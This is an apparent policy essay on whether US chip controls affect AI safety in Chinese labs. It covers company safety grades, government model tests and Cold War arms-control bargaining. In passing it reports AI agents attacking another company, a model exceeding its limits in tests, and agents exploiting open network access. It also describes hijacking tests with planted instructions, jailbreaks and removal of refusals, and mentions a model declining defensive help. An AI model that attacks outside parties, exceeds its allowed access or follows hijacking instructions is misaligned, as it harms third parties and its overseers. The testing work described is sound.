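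Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had a close domestic rival when it made this decision, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 less than a week before the news came out.

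#### Did the lead over China matter?

Break-ins, failures of containment and inadequate safeguards reportedly led to all these decisions. No company was reported as saying that its lead over China gave it time to pause, or that Chinese competition was a reason to cut a pause short. Political leaders did argue against slowing down in general. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for laboratories to slow frontier AI development together.

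A lead may have affected how long OpenAI paused without anyone mentioning it. Its managers might have resumed sooner if a Chinese laboratory had been a week behind. But even without a lead, they would have had reasons to pause, because their agents had attacked another company and continuing without better controls could have brought lawsuits, regulation or a worse incident.

The pauses also came after harm had occurred. In Amodei's version of the argument, the leader uses its time to find problems before a dangerous system can act. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra matches this most closely, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before the public could use the model. The July attack matches it less well, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable culprits a week after the attack ended.

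The summer pauses did not eliminate the American lead, and the measured gap between American and Chinese models seems to have widened in the autumn. This suggests that the companies could have been somewhat more cautious in the summer without losing their lead over China. A six-month pause, however, would have used up most or all of that lead.

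## Have the chip controls changed how carefully Chinese labs work?

Nobody has shown that the chip controls have changed how carefully Chinese labs work. The controls have probably delayed the most dangerous abilities in Chinese models, which helps even if the labs are no more careful. Chinese labs publish few safety results and get poor grades from outside assessors, but Chinese regulation and company habits explain this at least as well as a shortage of chips.

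A careful laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse harmful requests, publishes the test results, and keeps some way to correct or withdraw it. Evidence about how dangerous Chinese models are does not settle how carefully their developers work, since careful developers can still build a dangerous model and a careless laboratory's model may be harmless only because it is weak.

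### How denial could matter

| What denial might do | Effect on care | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave less compute and staff time for safety testing | Less care | Higher |
| Put Chinese laboratories further behind | Unclear | Lower for a while, because the models are weaker |
| Push companies towards efficient open-weight models | Less control after release | Higher for misuse, though defenders gain too |
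| Cut contact with foreign testers and standards bodies | Less care | Higher |

Falling behind could make a laboratory more or less careful, depending on how it sees its chances of taking the lead. In the race model, a laboratory is tempted to drop precautions if it could still overtake the leader, but gains nothing by dropping them if it is hopelessly behind.

### Promises and frameworks

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments were drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The companies promised, among other things, to keep safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and study the risks of frontier AI.

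The Alliance also helps CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, recruit companies for safety tests. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) judged the benchmark the best updated of three Chinese evaluations and reported that the 2026 round would measure how independently AI coding systems work.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "red lines" are dangers that developers should never accept, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

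The Laboratory also assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* described the findings as similar to those of Western laboratories. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

This work shows that Chinese researchers can test for catastrophic risks. It shows less about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which did not write the framework. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has the authority to demand other companies' models before release.

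### What the laboratories publish

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together.

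The percentage depends heavily on the counting method. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and did not apply a main model's result to its variants, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that released one model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by these figures, and said that a missing result did not prove that nobody had run a test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count can't show how far behind them the Chinese companies are.

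DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after making the model available to download. DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when a separate DeepSeek risk-control system screened its answers. People running a downloaded copy do not have DeepSeek's screening.

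Disclosure varies among the other companies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) reported no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Alibaba has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions.

Some technical papers are more candid. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found papers describing AI agents that used network access left open in their test environments and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. Colville could not tell whether a Chinese laboratory would announce an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities,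 but not to the public.

### Grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, compares companies in several countries in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The numbers in brackets are on a scale where an A is 4.

| Company | Home | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
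|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five American ones average 1.78. But xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral came last. Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta on current harms, an area that includes benchmark tests of how safely the models behave. The institute did not grade Moonshot.

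The panel said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It criticised all three for not publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades both fell from the D they received in the previous edition, in winter 2025.

These grades are not fully independent of the SemiAnalysis count, because a laboratory that tested thoroughly but published nothing would do badly on both. Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, which may have helped its score.

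### What government testers found

Government tests measure what the models do, regardless of what their developers publish. CAISI, the US unit that evaluates AI, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights and running them on its own servers.

CAISI first tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. It gave GLM-5.2 a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and planted malicious instructions in them using 31 publicly known attacks. None of the attacks hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

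To check for misuse, the testers sent 30 requests for hacking help that clearly stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when they included a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when ten tasks asked it, without openly malicious wording, to build a working attack on a browser component. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

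CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, as ordinary customers use them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloads it would run it. The comparison fairly shows what each user gets, but it exaggerates any difference in how well the companies trained the models themselves. The results also understate the danger of GLM-5.2, because users can alter the downloaded weights to remove its refusals altogether.

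CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek gave worse results. In September 2025 it reported security shortcomings that could put developers and consumers at risk (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

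In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (CAISI 2026). Its safeguards did not block attack-building or hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So the three Chinese laboratories' safeguards differed considerably. Z.ai's model had the best safeguards of the Chinese models CAISI compared, although the United States had put the company, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025.

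### Could chips explain the record?

To show that the controls changed how Chinese labs behave, a researcher would want to compare their behaviour before and after October 2022, but there is almost no evidence from before then. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023, and although Z.ai's series of language models began in 2021, nobody was grading their safety at the time.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT that November as two shocks to Chinese developers. Any later change in Chinese labs could be a response to either one.

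When Beijing began to regulate generative AI in 2023, its rules concentrated on preventing prohibited or politically sensitive content. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to Chinese regulators' contacts and laboratory leaders in Shanghai in July 2026, was told that "safety" mostly meant security and control of information. The laboratories generally treated it as a legal obligation, not a research priority. Beijing's latest safety framework, published in September 2026, warns that models may deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain resources without permission. But SemiAnalysis noted that the framework imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities.

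Regulation alone would therefore explain much of the pattern, since companies would put effort into political content, where the government can punish them, and much less into biology. Z.ai's weaker refusals on biological questions fit this explanation. A chip shortage explains them poorly, because teaching a model to refuse another category of question takes little compute compared with training the model.

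Access to chips doesn't predict the grades well either. xAI has more AI chips than most developers, and the American controls don't stop Mistral from buying them, yet both failed. Within China, Alibaba has far more resources than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Three companies are too few to rule out an effect, and Alibaba might have scored lower with fewer chips. But any effect of compute seems smaller than the effects of managers' choices and government requirements.

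### Does scarcity squeeze safety testing?

The most direct evidence comes from the people Graylin met. Several argued that labs short of compute were more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. They may be right, but they were unnamed and had an interest in the conclusion, since their most frequent request was for the United States to take companies off its export-control and sanctions lists.

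Chinese developers have also said publicly that they are short of compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into next-generation research, while his company was stretched thin and used most of its own to meet delivery demands. He was talking about research generally and did not say how the shortage affected safety work. If a laboratory has little compute left after serving customers, whatever it uses for safety work is unavailable for new models.

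Some of the missing tests would take little compute. CAISI gave each model up to 1 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each of 285 hacking challenges and up to 500,000 for each of 489 software problems, or at most about 530 million in total. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the testers allowed 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, or up to a billion more.

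DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that one of its servers, with eight H800 chips, could generate about 14,800 tokens a second. At that speed, one server would take about 28 hours to generate 1.5 billion tokens. Newer models are larger and slower, but even if they took ten times as long, 12 servers could finish in a day. DeepSeek trained V3 on the equivalent of 256 such servers.

A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why a company published no hacking or misuse results. It might explain why a laboratory tested only the final version of a model instead of every version during training, or why it did little research that requires training many experimental models. The shortage may also take up engineering time that could otherwise have gone to safety. Graylin counts the time Chinese laboratories spend adapting models to domestic chips among the shortage's burdens.

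Labs that got more compute would not necessarily use it for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling very powerful AI. *Fortune* reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it.

The evidence that chip shortages make labs less careful is therefore weak for basic testing. It is somewhat stronger, though still anecdotal, for research that needs a lot of computing power. A lab's records of how it divided its chips before and after a shortage would settle the question, but no Chinese lab has published them.

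### Does being behind make the models safer?

There is better evidence that the controls have affected how dangerous Chinese models are. Kimi K3 was tested on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack. The Decoder reports average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and the two Chinese models never did.

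The simulated network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone first gave it access.

So the lag matters for the hardest attacks but no longer protects the weakest targets. The American models got these scores with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions would refuse much of the work. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that an American company controls.

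The controls can account for only part of the lag. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but Chinese laboratories might have trailed American ones even without the controls, since they started later and have less money.

There is much less evidence that the lag has made anyone more careful. Chinese laboratories told Graylin that artificial general intelligence was one long-term goal among several, which suggests that they may feel less pressure to finish first. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not block hacking, while it was months behind. A lag could give laboratories time to copy the leaders' safety methods, but if they were doing so, published tests should be more common than SemiAnalysis found. Zhipu's reported release delays after the November 2026 rule would be the first good evidence for this benefit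 if the company used them to test its models more thoroughly, rather than only waiting for chips.

### Did the controls push companies towards open weights?

Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open-weight, according to *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to copies other people hold.

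A chip shortage could encourage this. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users can let other people run its model on their own hardware and still gain a reputation and some customers. A shortage also gives companies a reason to build efficient models, which are cheaper for anyone to run, including criminals.

#### The study of software copying

Jin and colleagues made the main attempt to measure this. They counted how often developers "forked" software projects on GitHub, or copied them into their own accounts, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the December 2024 rules. They compared AI language-model projects with other projects, and developers in China with those in the United States.

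Around these events, copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, a difference of 0.131. Jin and colleagues say this is consistent with a shift towards open AI under the controls, but they do not claim to have proved that the controls caused it.

There are several reasons to be cautious:

- They judged a developer's country by the time of day. Activity up to hour 17 counted as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so a developer working at 10 a.m. in New York would have counted as Chinese.
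- The CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy for American chipmaking, and the five-week windows around it and the October 2022 controls overlap.
- DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rules, which would have increased interest in open models whatever Washington did.
- Copying software is not the same as deciding to publish a model's weights, and neither one measures how carefully a company tested the model.

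The study also traces Chinese support for open technology back to a 2015 government strategy, long before the chip controls.

#### What the companies say

Companies give different reasons for publishing their models. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the advantage of closed models was temporary and that openness helped attract talented people. He also said that the bans on advanced chips, not money, were his company's problem, but he did not give the chip shortage as his reason for publishing models.

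DeepSeek's example persuaded other Chinese labs to release their models openly. *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* reports that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek for their own open releases. Interconnects' *China's top 19 open model labs* notes that Moonshot kept its first models, K1 and K1.5, closed and began to publish weights only after DeepSeek's R1 came out. The countrywide chip controls were more than two years old by then, so R1 looks like the more immediate cause.

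Lab leaders told Graylin that the choice to release open models was mainly commercial. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so companies need foreign users, and Alibaba has kept some of its models closed for business reasons. The USCC offers another explanation, that open models let Chinese factories and robot makers use AI cheaply. All these motives could exist even if American chips were freely available.

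The controls probably made it somewhat more attractive for Chinese labs to release their models openly, though they weren't necessary for this. DeepSeek, whose example the others followed, made its efficient models partly because its chips were restricted, so the controls could have indirectly influenced all the labs. If labs release models openly because chips are scarce, one that gains enough chips to serve its own customers should start to close its best models. More chips should make little difference if labs do it to win foreign users.

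#### How bad is open release?

Open release also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its defence because a closed American model had refused to help. Commey's model of AI releases shows when this benefit is large. In one of his illustrative cases, sophisticated attackers would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders would need about 1.43 years.

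In that case, after one year there is a 61% chance that the attackers already have a substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders do. Publishing the model at once therefore gives the attackers an expected gain of 39% of its value, and the defenders 50%. But Commey points out that casual criminals, who could not have found a substitute, would gain nearly all of its value. He counts the fact that the weights can't be recalled as a separate drawback.

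The danger can also grow after release. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open models with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from them. In every size class, the best of the adapted versions often matched or beat the originals on standard tests. A developer's safety tests at launch may therefore underestimate what its model will eventually be able to do.

### Have the controls cut off outside scrutiny?

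American chip rules may make Chinese laboratories less willing to let foreign institutes test their models, though the rules do not forbid it. Graylin found that export controls and listings had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance, and that people he met doubted the United States would honour an agreement.

Open weights have limited the damage, because CAISI and the UK institute can test a Chinese model without its developer's help once the weights are public. But they find problems only after anyone can download the model. Distrust would do the most harm to testing before release, which would need the company's cooperation.

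Chinese rules also separate laboratories from foreigners. Colville writes that Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Z.ai still answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire while on the American Entity List, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer it. In Shanghai, several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

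So there is little evidence that the controls have cut off scrutiny, and some evidence that they have not. A record of which Chinese companies foreign testers approached before a release, and why each company refused, would help show whether the reason was anger about the controls, secrecy or Chinese law.

### A test already under way

The November 2026 rule on remote access may allow a comparison that the 2022 rules did not. Tencent and Alibaba are less exposed to the new rule than smaller labs, but Chinese regulation applies to all of them, so a researcher could compare how the two groups change.

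Suppose the less exposed companies publish safety results at launch for two of every ten main models before the rule and three afterwards, while the exposed companies go from two to one. New Chinese regulations might explain the general rise of one. The exposed companies would then be two below the three expected from that rise, which would support the claim that chip scarcity reduces testing. If the exposed companies published more tests than the others and took longer to release finished models, that would suggest that a lag gives laboratories time to be careful. If they instead published smaller models and more open weights than the others, that would support the link between scarcity and openness.

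The comparison would need more than published results, since laboratories may test in private. Government testers could run the same misuse and hijacking tests on each company's models before and after the rule, with the same safeguards switched on. Only a handful of companies are involved, so one manager's decision could change the result. Chinese export policy could also affect it. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, which might lead companies to close their models for reasons unrelated to chips.

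## Does denying chips first win better limits later?

Even if the chip controls have not made Chinese laboratories more careful, Washington might be able to relax them in return for limits that would. The United States made such bargains over missiles during the Cold War, with mixed results. The chip controls are weaker bargaining tools than the weapons Washington successfully traded. American officials have relaxed some controls while negotiating with Beijing, but in exchange for minerals and calmer trade relations. No reported deal includes a Chinese concession on AI safety.

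### Acheson's "situations of strength"

Negotiating from strength means building up one's own position before seeking an agreement, so that the rival has more reason to compromise. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, argued for this in early 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR*, Love (1950) explained to a colleague that Acheson thought agreements with Moscow were useless unless they recorded something that was already a fact. Acheson's example was Berlin, where the Soviets had violated agreements on Western rights until the Western powers supplied the city by air, after which obstruction no longer helped Moscow.

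Acheson wanted to remove similar weaknesses elsewhere by giving American allies economic aid and arms. He argued that as weak areas became stronger, the "area of possible agreement" would grow. He saw no point in calling for talks before then, because they could succeed only through dangerous concessions. He also ruled out a preventive war, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

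The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1950) records the Secretary telling Congressman Christian Herter that the Soviets might be willing to retreat once they faced a united and well-armed West. The Secretary added that the United States must keep its strength even after an agreement, because relaxing would invite Moscow to break it.

Acheson wanted strength to bring about an agreement and then to hold the Soviets to it. A bargaining chip is different because a government acquires or keeps it partly in order to trade it away. Someone who follows Acheson would keep the chip controls after China accepted limits on its AI, while someone who sees them as a bargaining chip would lift some of them in exchange.

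Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* combines the two ideas. He hoped that the democracies' adversaries would eventually prefer to stop competing and accept a share of AI's benefits. A supporter of chip controls can make the same argument about safety. China has little reason today to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. If its leaders came to believe they could not catch up, they might accept inspections, either to get chips or to stop the United States from pulling further away. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the restrictions are "the key obstacle to China's AI progress", so he expected Chinese officials to raise them whatever Washington said.

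The Australian scholar Coral Bell thought the first decade of Acheson's policy had failed. According to the Kirkus review of her book, *Negotiation from Strength*, she found that the West was in a much worse negotiating position in 1960 than in 1950. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union also got stronger, and by 1960 it had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. Bell explained that the policy was popular because it appealed both to people who saw diplomacy as a way to reach compromises and to people who saw it as a way to continue a war. Chip controls have a similar mix of supporters, who can agree on building a lead without agreeing on when to use it.

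### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The American missile-defence programme that preceded the ABM Treaty is the standard example of a successful bargaining chip. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, saying that defences saved lives. The United States then announced a missile-defence system of its own, which the Nixon administration reshaped as Safeguard, and by 1970 Moscow had accepted the idea of limiting each side to one or two sites. On this account, the American programme persuaded the Soviet government to accept limits.

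The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 commentary, draws a different lesson. Congress repeatedly heard that a vote against missile defence would undercut American negotiators, and the funding still barely passed. The commentary points out that Congress and the public had strongly opposed paying for missile defence, the only bargaining chip that had ever been traded away. Washington may have given up something it could not have kept. The United States did complete its one planned site, in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close it almost as soon as it began operating in 1975.

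The trade may still have had value. Soviet planners may have feared what American engineers could do with missile defence more than Congress valued it, and such a difference makes a bargain easier. But the Pentagon's late bid for a four-to-one ratio of sites showed that a country becomes less willing to trade away a programme when the programme's prospects improve.

### NATO's 572 missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided both to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The plan included 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, and 464 slower cruise missiles. NATO was responding to the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. The first American missiles would not arrive for four years, so Moscow had time to negotiate their cancellation.

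In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, and Moscow at first refused. In 1982 the chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers for each side in Europe, but both governments rejected it. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks.

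Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

This is the best case for negotiating from strength. The treaty closely resembled the offer Moscow had rejected in 1981, before the American missiles were in place. NATO had also shown it was willing to trade by offering to limit the weapons in the same decision that approved them.

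But the missiles alone did not produce an agreement in 1983 or 1984. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that NATO's firmness could not explain the treaty by itself, and that Gorbachev's new thinking about security was essential. Jervis likewise tied the progress in arms control to Soviet liberalisation. They are probably right about why Moscow changed its mind. Still, without its own missiles in place, the United States would have had no similar weapons to give up in return for Gorbachev's SS-20s, and a treaty removing both sides' missiles would have been impossible.

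Reagan refused to trade another programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for missile defences partly based in space. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory, and the talks collapsed. Four months later, Gorbachev dropped that condition for an agreement on the intermediate-range missiles. So a government can refuse to negotiate about one advantage and still reach an agreement on something else, though Reagan's refusal at Reykjavik may have prevented much larger cuts to both sides' nuclear arsenals.

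### The warheads Washington kept

In the late 1960s the United States developed missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. These warheads, known as MIRVs, made striking first more tempting. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, 100 missiles with one warhead each can destroy 50 enemy missiles. With ten warheads each, the same 100 could destroy 500.

According to Potter (1977), supporters defended multiple warheads as a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, a precaution against Soviet missile defences, an argument in the domestic fight over American missile defences, and a bargaining chip. They rarely answered the main objection, that the weapons threatened the other side's land-based missiles. A programme with so many uses is hard to trade away, because each use will give someone in the government a reason to keep it.

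In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple warheads that favored its own side. The United States had already tested such warheads, and its proposal would have stopped the Soviets from testing theirs and required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and the United States began deploying the weapons that year.

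SALT I then limited missiles but not warheads. A US Defense Department history gives the ceilings for land-based missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and attributes the difference to America's technological advantage. That advantage did not last, because the Soviets tested multiple warheads in 1973 and soon deployed them on larger missiles that could carry more than the American ones.

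Under the two ceilings, the advantage in warheads could pass from the United States to the Soviet Union. With three warheads on every American missile and one on every Soviet missile, the United States would have had 3,162 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,618. With six on every Soviet missile, the Soviet Union would have had 9,708. Neither country converted all its missiles, but American strategists worried in the late 1970s about an attack on their own silos.

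Both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972, according to an official's estimate in *Reflections the SALT Process*. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with multiple warheads before it arrived. Historians have also judged the decision harshly. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper by Kienenger, calls it "the MIRV-Mistake" in its subtitle. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1993 to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect.

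The three cases suggest that a bargaining chip works if its owner is willing to trade it, the rival wants what the owner is offering, and its value lasts until they agree. NATO's missiles met all three conditions. Washington would not trade away multiple warheads while it had the advantage in them, and by the time it wanted limits, it had lost that advantage.

### Would Washington trade the chip controls?

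Lifting a chip control would give China more compute, whereas the US-Soviet agreement to destroy intermediate-range missiles left both countries with fewer missiles. A bargain over chips would therefore reduce the shared danger only if the limits China accepted did more good than the extra chips did harm. Washington also could not take the chips back if China broke its promises, the kind of problem Acheson worried about.

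Officially, Washington is not offering this trade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US trade representative Jamieson Greer had kept controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines out of September's talks in New York. These are the controls Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. In November, American officials repeated that export controls were not up for negotiation.

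In practice, however, both governments have linked chips to trade:

- In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls.
- In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It widened those controls in October.
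- Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed a truce. China suspended its measures for a year, and BIS did the same with its rule on affiliates of listed companies.
- Trump's permission for H200 sales came a few weeks later. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it as an arrangement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", though the months of lobbying by Huang also played a part.

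None of the reported terms concerned AI safety. China did not promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, secure their weights or limit any training run. The conditions on H200 licences cover matters such as supply and resale. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI should not make major military decisions on its own, but Mint reported no American concession on chips in return.

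China has used its minerals as leverage more successfully than the United States has used its AI chips. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American buyers have few alternatives. Beijing gave up very little in the truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had suspended the measures aimed at the United States but kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military.

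After the November rule on remote access, China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington had violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. It still extended the suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described this as keeping a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Short suspensions let Beijing ask for something in return each time one is due for renewal.

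If Washington needs to relax chip controls to keep minerals coming from China, it has less left to offer in return for AI inspections or testing. Finding other suppliers would therefore strengthen its bargaining position on AI safety, although new mines and refineries take years to build.

#### Who can make the offer?

Trump is often more willing to sell chips than his advisers are. After Trump helped to bring Huang back to Nvidia, Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Beijing now knew Trump "believes in tech exports to China". If Beijing expects him to loosen the controls for commercial reasons, it has no reason to accept limits on its AI in return. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was showing some patience while Washington decided what it wanted.

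Congress may limit what any president can offer. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, its temporary ban on Blackwell sales would apply whatever Beijing promised. This would make denial more credible and a trade more difficult. Lawmakers who wanted denial to be credible and a trade to remain possible could let the president waive the ban if China accepted particular safety measures. Beijing would then at least know what it had to do to get the chips.

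### Does Beijing want the chips?

The "paucity" of H200 orders that Bessent described may reflect Beijing's restrictions more than weak demand from Chinese companies. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that companies need Nvidia's computing power, but that Beijing is holding back large imports because it doesn't want to rely on American technology. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

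Beijing has not refused the chips entirely. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that officials would let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek buy limited quantities for training models, but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for answering users' requests. Total approvals might be below 200,000 chips, less than a third of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

An American negotiator would be dealing with the Chinese government, so its view matters most. Permission to sell H200s won't win many concessions from officials who are keeping H200s out. They might concede more for permission to buy the latest chipmaking machines, which would help China make its own chips. But selling those machines would permanently weaken the American position, because a factory can go on making chips after the agreement ends.

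Washington could instead promise not to add new controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Such a promise would resemble NATO's 1979 offer more than a sale of chips would, because NATO was bargaining over missiles it had not yet deployed. China would get no new chips, and Washington could resume tightening if Beijing broke the agreement. American officials would have to be sincere, though, and the November rule, released three days before a summit, gave Beijing reason to doubt them.

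### A bargaining chip that loses value

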